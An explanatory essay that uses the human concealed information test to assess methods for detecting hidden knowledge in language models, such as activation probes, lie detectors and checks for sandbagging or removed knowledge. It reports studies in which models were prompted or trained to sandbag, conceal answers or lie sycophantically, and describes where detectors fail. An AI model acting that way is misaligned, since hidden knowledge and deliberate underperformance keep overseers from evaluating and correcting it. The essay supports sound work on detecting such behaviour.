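# Testing AI systems for concealed knowledge: what the concealed information test teaches and where it stops applying

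## How the concealed information test works and what an activation probe reads

The concealed information test (CIT) tests whether a person recognises a detail they deny knowing. Suppose someone has stolen a watch from a shop, and only the thief and the police know what is missing. An examiner fits a suspect with sensors, asks which accessory the thief took, and names five in turn: a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch, a ring. The suspect answers "No" each time. If the suspect's body reacts more strongly to "watch" than to the other four, round after round, the examiner infers that the suspect knows what the thief took.

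The watch is the key item, and the four other accessories are control items. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) uses this example to explain how Japanese police examiners run the test. They leave 20 to 30 seconds between items and go through the set three to five times in varying order. Sensors record skin conductance (which rises with sweating), breathing, heart rate and the pulse in a finger. Before the test, the examiner shows the suspect every item and asks whether any is a cause for concern. A suspect who bought a watch last week might react to the word for that reason alone, so the examiner would then replace the item or drop the question.

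### Why the true detail stands out

Most researchers attribute the stronger reaction to the orienting response, a short burst of bodily changes that occurs when attention turns to something new or significant. The Soviet physiologist Evgeny Sokolov and later researchers found that a stimulus with special significance produces a larger burst than a neutral one, and that this burst fades more slowly with repetition. The thief reacts more strongly to "watch" than to "brooch" because only "watch" has this significance.

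Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, sets out the evidence for this account. Informed people respond to the key item with the usual orienting pattern: skin conductance rises, the heart slows, breathing becomes shallower and the pupils widen. The reaction weakens as the examiner repeats the items, and it is stronger when the key item appears less often. But some findings fit the theory poorly. The heart can stay slow for 15 seconds after a key item, while orienting theory predicts a return to normal within about five seconds. An experiment on the startle reflex also did not find the predicted difference between key and control items.

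A newer view adds a second process, in which people who want to escape detection try to suppress their reactions and the effort itself changes the body. *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which some participants tried to suppress their reactions and others let them show. Skin conductance rose for the key item in both groups, but the heart slowed and breathing became shallower only in the group that was concealing. Feng and colleagues then looked for the same split in brain waves. Of the 40 people whose data they analysed, half stole a pair of earrings in a staged crime and tried to suppress their reactions, while the other half watched a video of the theft and reacted naturally. An early positive wave was larger for the earrings in both groups. A slow negative wave at the front of the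 head, peaking almost two seconds after the word appeared, was larger only among the concealers. That last result is suggestive at most, because it came from an exploratory analysis and the groups also differed in whether they had stolen anything. Still, skin conductance and heart rate may well measure partly different things, with skin conductance reflecting recognition and heart rate reflecting the effort to hide it.

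An uninformed subject, who does not know what the thief took, has no reason to react more to the watch than to the other four items, so the key item draws the largest reaction by chance about one time in five. The examiner can ask about further details until a run of such chance results is as improbable as the case requires. This protection lasts only while the details stay secret, and it does not cover an innocent person who knows what was taken.

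### The comparison question test

Most polygraph examiners outside Japan use a different procedure, the comparison question test, which asks about the offence directly. According to the US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the examiner mixes questions about the crime ("Did you rob the shop last night?") with comparison questions about general misconduct ("Have you ever stolen anything?"). In the common version, the examiner's instructions lead innocent people to answer "No" to the comparison questions, which for most of them is a lie. In another version, the examiner tells the examinee to lie on these questions. In both versions, the examiner expects an innocent person to react more to the comparison questions and a guilty person to react more to the questions about the crime.

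Both tests compare reactions to different questions, but an innocent suspect can immediately tell which question is the accusation in the comparison question test, while not knowing which accessory matters in the CIT. This matters because, as Ben-Shakhar notes, no bodily response is specific to lying, and in a real investigation both honest and deceptive suspects are highly aroused when asked whether they did it. The National Research Council likewise found that truthful people can fear being judged deceptive, and that this fear affects the measurements.

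### From Lykken's experiments to routine police work

Research on concealed knowledge goes back to the 1940s, but two experiments by the American psychologist David Lykken, published in 1959 and 1960, made the method known. Both measured only skin conductance. The 1959 experiment used mock crimes and identified 88 per cent of the "guilty" participants without misclassifying an innocent one. In the 1960 experiment, Lykken tested 20 people on 25 details of their own lives and detected all 20 people. Lykken called the procedure the guilty knowledge test, and older papers use that name.

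Other researchers added measurements of breathing and heart rate, and later of brain activity. Much of the brain research relies on the P300, a positive change in voltage at the scalp that begins about 300 milliseconds after a rare and meaningful stimulus. The usual arrangement adds a target item that requires its own response, which keeps the examinee attentive (Rosenfeld, Davydova and colleagues, 2019, *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol*).

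Japan is the only country where police routinely use the CIT. In *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, Matsuda, Nittono and Allen (2012) reported that the test had been in official use there for about 50 years, and that about 100 trained examiners gave about 5,000 tests a year. The 2019 article by Matsuda and colleagues gives the same numbers of examiners and tests. Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, confirm that Japanese investigators still use the test frequently but give no count, so the 5,000 is best treated as a long-standing round number.

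Japanese police no longer use the comparison question test. Their examiners usually ask a suspect four to seven CIT questions, each about a different detail, and report on each question separately instead of combining the results into a verdict of guilt. Investigators then interpret the results together. For example, if a suspect recognises the time and place of a theft but not where in the building the stolen object was, that suspect may only have driven the thief there. Examiners also run a "searching" version, in which they do not know the answer. When a woman is missing, they may name five cities and "another city", and if the suspect reacts to one of them, the police look there first. Although Japan's Supreme Court admitted polygraph evidence in 1968, lawyers and judges discuss the results in court in only a few of the 5,000 cases a year.

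### Reading a language model from the inside

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts well. They then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model can give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. It may do this because a user tells it to, or because its training has led it to sandbag, which means to underperform deliberately on a test. A model that doesn't know the correct answer can give the same wrong answer in the same words.

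Closer study of a model's text may not reveal what it is concealing. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) used either further training or a prompt to make models hide what they knew about a topic such as athletes or wars. They then had the models write short stories on unrelated themes and trained a classifier to distinguish these from stories by unaltered models. The classifier was right more than 95 per cent of the time when the models had been trained to conceal, apparently because the training had made their writing less fluent and more repetitive. When the models had been prompted to conceal, accuracy reached at most 73 per cent on models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, even if the classifier had been trained on stories from the model being tested. It was no better than chance on Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The task was hard because an unrelated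 story contains nothing like a key item, and well-chosen questions might reveal more. Still, the results are a reason to look for a measurement that does not depend on the text.

A model's activations are the counterpart of a person's bodily responses. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then transforms these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens, until the final layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The lists produced along the way are the activations. The model's weights stay fixed from one question to the next, but its activations change with every input, so any reaction to a particular item must appear in the activations. Anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record them all.

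An activation probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists as its input. In the linear kind, each number in the list has a coefficient, and the probe's score is the sum of the products plus a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here the x's are the activations, d is the length of the list, and the w's and b come from training. To build a probe for truth, researchers might collect a thousand statements, label each one true or false, run them through the model, and save the activations at a chosen layer for the last token of each statement. A standard fitting procedure then finds coefficients that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores. The researchers then test the probe on statements not used in the fitting. The coefficients define a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score measures how far the activations lie along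 it. Several groups have found that such probes can be used to identify whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false.

Rosenfeld and colleagues, like most of their field, call the key item the "probe" and the control items "irrelevants". From here on, "probe" means only the classifier, and "key item" means the true detail.

A linear probe picks up whatever separates the labelled groups, which may not be what the researcher meant to measure. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), one probe achieved a nearly perfect score of 0.985, but it was reading which answer the model was about to give. It fell to chance on a check where the model's output conflicted with its belief.

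Dingeto's own method copies the design of the CIT. The model receives a multiple-choice question together with its options, and Dingeto records the activations at the last token of each option. For a set of questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal, Dingeto subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from the activation of the right one, and averages these differences over all the questions. The result is a direction, w. On a new question each option j receives the score

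r_j = x_j · w

where x_j is that option's list of activations and the dot stands for the same sum of products as before. The option with the highest score counts as the one that the model recognises. The wrong options thus serve as the necklace and the brooch. Since the tester need not know the answer to the new question, the procedure most resembles the searching version of the human test. Dingeto calls it "reference-free", because it needs neither a separate honest model nor an outside collection of true statements. Fitting the direction does still take questions with known answers, although a variant without labels found a similar direction.

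Some evidence suggests that the model's own computation uses this direction. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, the model chose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. Adding the direction therefore affects the answer but is far from fully controlling it.

### What "the model knows X but says Y" means

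An examiner testing a person for concealed knowledge can rely on the ordinary idea of memory, but testing a program requires a definition that someone can check. Dingeto defines concealed knowledge by the model's behaviour in two conditions. A model knows the answer to a question if it answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal the answer. It conceals the answer if it knows it in this sense but gives a different one in the condition under test. For example, a model knows and conceals the capital of Australia if it picks Canberra when asked plainly but Sydney when a prompt tells it to mislead the user.

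Lucky guesses would spoil the definition, so for the detector described next Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. A model that always picks the first of four options is right in one rotation out of four and fails. The detector subtracts the score of the option that the model gave from the highest score of any option:

D = max r_j − r_given

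D is zero when the model gives the answer it recognises most strongly, small when no option stands out, and large when the model recognises one option but gives another. When a prompt told eight open models to contradict what they knew, the basic readout identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions whose answers the models did not know, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

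Under this definition, any wrong answer counts as concealment if the model knows the right one, whatever caused the error, so the model need not be aware of concealing anything or intend to. The definition also requires an honest condition for comparison. For models trained to conceal, Dingeto uses a copy saved before that training, which a developer will usually have but an outside auditor may not. The definition must also separate hidden knowledge from lost knowledge. Dingeto counts knowledge as hidden if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it back, and as erased otherwise, even though a little further training might recover some of it.

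### Counting the errors

Any such test, on people or models, makes two kinds of mistake, and their names are easy to confuse. The National Research Council illustrates both kinds with 10,000 imaginary criminal suspects, half of whom are deceptive.

| | Deceptive | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 4,000 | 800 | 4,800 |
| Test clears | 1,000 | 4,200 | 5,200 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

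Sensitivity is the share of deceptive people whom the test flags, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people whom it flags, here 800 of 5,000, or 16 per cent. The base rate is the share of deceptive people among everyone tested, here 50 per cent. To judge how likely it is that a flagged suspect is deceptive, an investigator needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are deceptive, here 4,000 of 4,800, or 83 per cent. Unlike sensitivity and the false positive rate, it depends directly on the base rate. If 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, the same test would flag 1,606 people, of whom 8 would be spies.

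The counts also depend on the threshold, which is the score above which the tester treats a result as suspicious. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test in the table has an AUROC of 0.90. A test with an AUROC of 0.80 could flag half of the deceptive people and 12 per cent of the truthful ones or, with a lower threshold, 88 per cent of the deceptive people and half of the truthful ones.

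Interpreting an AUROC requires knowing which two groups are being compared. In the table they are liars and truth-tellers, whereas in a CIT they would be informed and uninformed people. Dingeto compares questions that the model answered wrongly despite knowing the answer (the positive cases) with questions whose answers it did not know (the negative cases). On a password-locked model, which reveals what it knows only when the prompt contains a password, the activation detector reached an AUROC of 0.892, and a detector using only outward behaviour reached 0.845. On another model, altered by a technique called circuit-breaking, the behavioural detector was slightly ahead, at 0.860 against 0.848. Combining the two detectors worked better than using either alone on both models, so reading activations seems to complement questioning a model rather than replace it.

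Psychologists and police examiners have had more than sixty years to work out how to choose the items, take the measurements and judge the results of a CIT. They developed these methods on people, who learn what they are concealing by living through an event or hearing about it, and whose bodies react to it mostly involuntarily. The question is which of their design rules still apply when the subject is a language model.

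## Deciding whether to test for knowledge or for lying

Suppose a developer suspects that a model is deliberately doing badly on a chemistry exam. The developer can ask the model whether it gave its best answers and look for signs that the reply is a lie, as in the comparison question test. Or the developer can measure whether the model reacts differently to the correct options on the exam, as in the concealed information test. This choice comes first in the design because it determines what the tester has to know in advance and what a positive result will mean.

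With human suspects, most researchers prefer to test for knowledge. Lying has no distinctive bodily response, and honest people also sweat when accused of robbery. Ben-Shakhar notes that most examiners who use the comparison question test still believe it is highly accurate, and attributes this partly to their checking results against confessions. Investigators press for a confession when they already think a suspect is guilty, so the confessions that follow a test tend to agree with its result.

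### Whether a lie leaves its own trace in a model

A more general version of the objection might apply to language models, though the original can't because they have no sweat glands. A detector trained on lies and honest answers detects whatever separates the two sets. If that is something other than lying, the detector will miss lies that lack it and flag honest answers that have it.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues looked for this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026. They wanted lies that models had produced themselves, not scripted ones. Typically they asked a model a question neutrally, took the answer as its belief, and asked again under some pressure to answer differently. In one case they told the model that it was a chess program rated 1160 and would be deleted if its rating passed 1200, then asked it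 for a checkmate in two moves. In another, they starred a wrong option after several examples in which the starred option had been right, and models often chose it and then justified it on other grounds. The 12 settings yielded about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. About a quarter of the labels changed when OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed them with all the background information.

The researchers then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer the question "Did you lie?", training on half of the lie types and holding out the other half for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting without training. Adding more settings to the training data did not help. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely detect sandbagging, although one trained on cases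 where a model denied a different sort of ability also worked on deliberately bad chess.

Given that exception, Hopkins and colleagues think each detector learned surface features of its settings, such as a claim of inability. They also give reasons to doubt that all the examples were lies. The process that explains an answer may have no access to the process that chose it, in which case a model that followed the star is not hiding it. A model that agrees with a mistaken user may be reacting to a cue, without planning to mislead. A model told to act as a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs while playing the role. A test for knowledge only has to establish what the model believed, while labeling a statement a lie also requires showing that it contradicted that belief and, on stricter definitions, that the model meant to mislead.

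The failure might be limited to detectors of this kind, which are language models answering a question. The largest model in the study, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting. Activation probes have a similar weakness, even though they don't depend on what a model reports about itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared seven types of probe and found that more complex probes improved results only in some cases, while the choice of lies in the training data substantially changed what the probes detected.

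*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel to the nervous honest suspect. It tested eight probes from earlier work on cases where the honest answer broke an instruction. For example, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe would compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight probes mostly rated the wrong answers as more truthful. The eighth passed, but it ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests. Models are trained both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a probe meant to detect dishonesty can easily pick up disobedience instead.

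Von Klinski and colleagues also asked models factual questions while the models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes distinguished these false answers from the true ones that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. However, the two sets of answers followed different prompts. When the researchers placed both sets after the same character prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

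A probe of their own held up much better, scoring 0.98 in both conditions. They had trained it on simple facts, including cases where the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt meant saying something false. It detects whether a statement differs from what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, so it flags the flat-earther whether or not the role-play counts as a lie. This makes the most robust lie probe in the comparison close to a test for knowledge.

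Models may still have a general signal for falsehood. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one kind of truth at a time: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. These probes transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. A single probe trained on all five kinds and on sycophantic lies did well on all of them. A shared direction therefore exists, but a tester without examples of the relevant lie may not find it. The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant seems to make it harder to find. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw versions of two Llama models, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

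Wider training data also helps. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families of examples, and the probes also detected kinds of lie outside that set. *Rift* (2026) goes further and argues for a deception signature shared across models and languages. A probe trained only on English lies ranked lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, though a check for prompt length gave mixed results across model families. The strong form of the objection, that a lie detector has nothing to find, is therefore probably wrong for language models. The weaker form still holds, because the tester can't tell in advance whether a detector will recognise a kind of lie missing from its training data.

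The two approaches can be compared directly when a model denies knowing something. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used cases in which a model had answered a question about hazardous material with "I do not know the answer." Of these replies from Llama 3.3 70B, 78 were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. The replies were worded identically, so their text could not be used to tell the lies from the honest answers.

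The researchers first tried directions built from role-play, subtracting a model's average activations when it played honest characters from those when it played deceptive ones. On Llama and on Alibaba's Qwen, the three main directions of this kind did no better than random ones. They mostly reflected how a denial is worded. To build a direction for knowledge instead, the researchers had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can. They put the same scripted denial after each question and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question. Still, it measured whether the model knew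 the answer, which is the only way the two sets of replies differed by definition.

### What recognition proves

A positive result in a CIT shows that the subject knows the key item, but not that the subject is hiding it, has lied about it or means any harm. Ben-Shakhar makes the same point about suspects, who may have learned a detail in some other way, so establishing guilt takes further investigation. The suspect's own denial makes the result incriminating, because someone who says "I have no idea what was stolen" and then reacts to the watch every time has to explain that reaction.

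With a model, a wrong answer often takes the place of the denial, and it is a poor substitute. Models can know an answer and fail to produce it when nothing pushes them to conceal it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, demonstrated this with a definition of knowledge that does not depend on any single reply. For each question they collected many possible answers, some correct and some incorrect, and scored them all by some method. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one:

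K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K is 1 if the scoring method ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. The score can come from outside the model, for example from the model's probability of writing the answer, or from inside, using a linear probe on its activations. If the inside score gives a clearly higher K than any outside score, the model has hidden knowledge by the researchers' definition.

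One of the researchers' questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The researchers paired each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The model gave the correct answer the higher probability in three of them, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, although the model never gave "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 answers.

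Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best outside score, though the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When the candidates always included a correct answer, the probe put one first only 32 per cent of the time. The researchers kept the people and products in the probe's training questions separate from those in the test, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

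This experiment gave the models no reason to hide anything. The researchers compare the effect to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A tester who saw only the probe's ranking and the reply "BMW" might conclude that the model was concealing who made the bus.

Dingeto's definition avoids this mistake because it counts an answer as known only if the model gives it when asked plainly, so the Volvo question would not qualify. A tester who wants to show concealment therefore needs to read the activations and also ask the same question with and without the suspected reason to hide the answer. If the model answers correctly when no rating limit applies and incorrectly when one does, a tip-of-the-tongue failure is no longer a good explanation. Intent is even harder to show. A model that denies knowing how to make a poison may be doing what its developer trained it to do, and a recognition test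 could not distinguish it from a model with a plan of its own.

A model may represent knowing something separately from declining to talk about it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a finding by Galeone and colleagues that the direction for a model's recognition of a subject was at right angles to the direction for its refusal to answer questions about it. If so, a good measurement of one gives little information about the other.

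### The cost of needing an answer

A CIT requires the examiner to have the true detail, or at least a list that contains it. The comparison question test does not, because an examiner can ask "Did you do it?" in any case. According to the National Research Council, US agencies screen employees with direct questions because no particular event has taken place, so there are no details to ask about. The details in a CIT must also have plausible alternatives. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, point out that this rules out questions with only two answers, such as whether the robber wore a mask.

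In 1993 Podlesny reviewed FBI case records and estimated that examiners could have used a CIT in only 13.1 per cent of the cases in which they used a polygraph. Ben-Shakhar, who quotes the figure, doubts that it is a real limit. The estimate assumes that a test needs at least four questions, but experiments have obtained good results with fewer, even with one, when the examiner repeated it and combined several bodily measurements. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the test's use in Japan, where police have relied on it for decades. Ben-Shakhar gives more weight to professional habit, since only 5 of the 20 certified polygraph schools in the United States formally taught the CIT. Japanese examiners also visit crime scenes early to look for usable details. The 13.1 per cent may therefore reflect how the FBI worked at the time as much as what its cases allowed.

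The searching version relaxes the requirement, but the examiner can no longer compare a key item with its controls. In the first experiment to try this on both informed and uninformed people, Meixner and Rosenfeld had participants plan a mock terrorist attack and measured their P300 responses to lists of possible details. They compared each person's largest response with the second largest. Everyone has a largest response, but it should be much larger than the others in someone who recognises an item. The test detected 10 of the 12 informed participants with no false positives, and the AUROC was 0.979. It was much worse at identifying what a person knew, which matters when police need a detail such as a bomb's location, and found only 21 of the 36 true details.

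The list must still include the truth. The planned attack was on Houston. If the researchers had not known that, they could have listed the city only by luck. Rosenfeld told Time magazine that in counter-terrorism the test would need "some chatter and intel" to begin with.

Wolsink and colleagues tried to test for concealed knowledge without a list of possible answers. Their 81 participants imagined belonging to a terrorist group, and about half of them learned where the group had planted a bomb on the road from Kabul to Islamabad. All then watched a dot move along the road on a map while sensors recorded their skin conductance and breathing. In the informed group, skin conductance rose and breathing became shallower as the dot passed the bomb's location. Searching the quarter of the road around the point where a person's skin response was largest would have found the bomb about 45 per cent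 of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. This result came from an exploratory analysis and is a weak lead, but it shows that a range can sometimes replace a list if the possible answers lie along a line.

### Which AI tests come with an answer

Recognition tests are best suited to capability exams. A multiple-choice exam on hazardous chemistry comes with an answer key and plausible wrong options for every question, and it often has hundreds of questions, whereas a police examiner struggles to find four. The suspected deception here is sandbagging, on which Hopkins and colleagues had the least success with detectors trained on other lies. But the advantage is limited to abilities that can be tested by picking out an answer. A tester who suspects a model of pretending it can't complete a week-long programming project has no correct option to show it.

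Developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by further training, and want to check that it has gone. They know what they tried to remove, so they have the key items. They need to know whether the knowledge is still there, and it hardly matters whether the model is concealing it. A test for lying would be the wrong choice, because a model that can no longer say how to culture a pathogen may be honest about that and still carry the information in its parameters. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can encode information about a fact after further training has left them unable to recall it.

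Censored facts are a little harder to test for. Models developed in China often make false statements on politically sensitive subjects, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 questions on such subjects to test their probes. A tester with independent sources knows the true answer and can present it alongside the official one. But the official answer may be a poor control item, because a model trained to repeat it may also react to it strongly.

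When the question is what a model is trying to achieve, nobody knows the right answer in advance. A developer may still suspect, for example, that the model favours one company's products or invents citations on certain topics. The developer can list these suspected goals alongside goals the model is unlikely to have, and run a searching test. Hollinsworth and colleagues did something related with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They asked each one about a goal it had and about goals it did not have. The comparison with a stolen watch is looser here, because a thief knows what he took, but training can give a model a tendency without making it aware of that tendency. A negative result might therefore mean that the goal is absent, or that the model pursues it but cannot recognise a description of it.

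That leaves goals that nobody has thought of. The developer could copy the Japanese practice of adding "another city" to the list by adding "some other goal", but a reaction to it would only be a reason to keep looking. Otherwise the developer has to watch what the model does, or ask it whether it is pursuing anything it has not disclosed. Judging the reply takes a lie detector that works on a lie unlike any in its training data. The model might also avoid the question, and as Hopkins and colleagues point out, a lie detector can only score what a model asserts.

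## Choosing the key item and its controls

The false positive rate of a concealed information test depends on how well the examiner matches the control items to the key item. Even when they match perfectly, an innocent suspect reacts most to the key item, the stolen watch, about one time in five, so the examiner also asks which door the thief used, which floor he went to and what he carried the watch away in. A question counts as a hit when the true detail draws the largest reaction.

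### Setting the false positive rate in advance

Suppose the examiner asks n questions, each with one key item among k alternatives. If an uninformed person is equally likely to react most to any of the alternatives, and the result on one question has no bearing on the next, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of sixes in n rolls of a die. The probability of exactly h hits is

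P(h) = C(n, h) × (1/k)^h × (1 − 1/k)^(n − h)

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h questions out of n. With six questions and five alternatives, the probability of exactly four hits is 15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8², or 1.54 per cent. Five hits add 0.15 per cent, and six hits add less than 0.01. An examiner who flags anyone with at least four hits will therefore flag 1.7 per cent of uninformed people. With ten questions and a cut-off of six hits, the figure is 0.6 per cent. The comparison question test allows no such calculation, because nobody knows in advance how strongly an honest person will react to an accusation.

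Asking more questions also helps to catch people who do know. The table shows the share of people flagged under three assumptions about the chance of a hit on each question. An uninformed person has a 20 per cent chance when the items are well matched. The other two figures are illustrative. They assume a 40 per cent chance for an uninformed person when the key item stands out, and a 70 per cent chance for an informed person, who will sometimes react more to another item.

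| Questions | Hits needed | Uninformed, matched items (20%) | Uninformed, key item stands out (40%) | Informed (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4% | 16% | 49% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.7% | 18% | 74% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% | 17% | 85% |

Experiments support this, at least when the experimenter controls who learns what. Lykken's 1959 mock-crime test flagged no innocent participants, and a later meta-analysis found an average hit rate of 83 per cent and an average false positive rate of 4 per cent (Seymour, Baker and Gaunt, 2013, *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*). Ben-Shakhar reports that the average effect on skin conductance was 1.99 standard deviations in experiments with at least six questions and 1.45 in those with fewer. He urges investigators to find as many suitable details as they can.

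### Items that are not equally plausible

Suppose a robber threatened a cashier with a gun, and the examiner names a gun, a rope, a bottle, an umbrella and a walking stick. Most people would guess the gun, and an innocent suspect who does so may well react to it most. Even among plausible alternatives, a detail can stand out because the word is alarming or means something to the suspect. Japanese examiners go through the items before the test, which can reveal a personal meaning but does not help with a word that alarms everybody.

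The fourth column of the table shows how often the test flags uninformed people if the key item draws their largest reaction on 40 per cent of questions instead of 20. The six-question test flags 18 per cent of them. The ten-question test is hardly better, at 17 per cent, because extra questions average out chance but not bias. An examiner can check for bias by asking people unconnected with the case to guess the true details. If they guess right much more than one time in five, the examiner needs better controls.

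Errors can also be correlated across questions. If the examiner always names the true detail third, an innocent person who tends to react most to the third item will score a hit on every question. If all six questions always give the same result, the false positive rate returns to 20 per cent, the same as for a single question. Related details can also correlate errors, since someone who guesses that the thief took a watch will also guess that he went to the watch counter.

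In a laboratory, the researcher can draw key items at random, so that a striking item is no more likely to be chosen than any other. Seymour and colleagues had a pool of 66 photographs of unfamiliar faces, matched for brightness, and picked six at random as the key items for each of their 60 participants. One group studied their six faces beforehand and then denied knowing them. For the other group the key faces were new, so the researchers could count any apparent recognition as a false positive. A police examiner can't choose the key item at random, because the thief already chose the watch, perhaps for being the most eye-catching thing in the shop.

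### Innocent people who know the answer

The calculation also holds only if the details have stayed secret. An innocent person may have read about the watch in a newspaper or heard about it from a detective during questioning. In most of the experiments Ben-Shakhar reviews, these "informed innocents" reacted more to the key items than uninformed people did, although the researchers could still tell them apart from the guilty.

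One proposed remedy is to ask about actions instead of facts. An informed innocent who answers "No" to "Was it a watch that the thief took?" is lying, but the same answer to "Did you take the watch?" is true. When Bradley and colleagues compared the two formats, asking about actions significantly reduced false positives among informed innocents, but the rate was still 50 per cent. In a more recent experiment by Gamer, informed innocents were indistinguishable from the guilty in both formats. If the reaction comes mainly from recognising a significant item, there is little reason to expect rewording the question to remove it.

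Even a few innocent suspects who know the details can cause most of the false positives. If one innocent suspect in ten has heard the details, and the test flags half of those who have, the false positive rate for a six-question test rises from 1.7 per cent to about 6.5 per cent (0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 50).

Adding target items, which keep the examinee attentive, somewhat reduced false positives among informed innocents. Delaying the test also helps. In two experiments, informed innocents reacted just like the guilty when tested immediately after the mock crime, but less strongly when tested later, because they had forgotten more of the details. Real investigations usually involve a delay, but it is less likely to protect an innocent person who follows the case in the news and keeps being reminded of the details.

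The preview that Japanese examiners give also lets a suspect say that a detective has already mentioned the watch. A guilty suspect could falsely say the same, and the examiner would lose a question, but no innocent person would be harmed. Verschuere and Crombez found that a preview does not make the test less valid. Ben-Shakhar advises against using the test on details that have leaked, and takes the low false positive rates in two studies of Israeli police cases as a sign that little had leaked there.

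### Facts that a model has read

A language model has been trained on most public facts, so it resembles a suspect who has read every newspaper. Whether this matters depends on what the tester wants to establish. A tester who suspects sandbagging on a chemistry exam only has to show that the model has learned the answers, not where it learned them. But if a company suspects that a developer trained a model on its confidential report, facts that have also appeared in the press are useless as key items, because any model might have learned them there.

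This second task is called membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The usual evidence is that the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how often such a test wrongly flags an absent text when a similar one was in the training data. They took 200 news articles that existed in several slightly different versions and trained 128 copies of the open model Pythia-2.8B on varying selections. They set the threshold so that the test would flag 1 per cent of absent articles when no similar version was in the training data. When a similar version was present, the test flagged 99.7 per cent of absent articles. For articles without near-copies, the rate stayed at 1 to 2 per cent.

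The models in this experiment are informed innocents, and the same weighted average applies. If one absent article in ten had a near-copy in the training data, the overall false positive rate would be about 11 per cent instead of 1. Removing near-copies above a set level of similarity and retraining did not solve the problem. Less similar versions remained, and for these the test flagged 92 to 99 per cent of absent articles at a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent. For paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original, the rate was only 10 per cent, so the test was mostly detecting shared phrases. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the training data contained the content in some form, but poor evidence that it contained a particular document.

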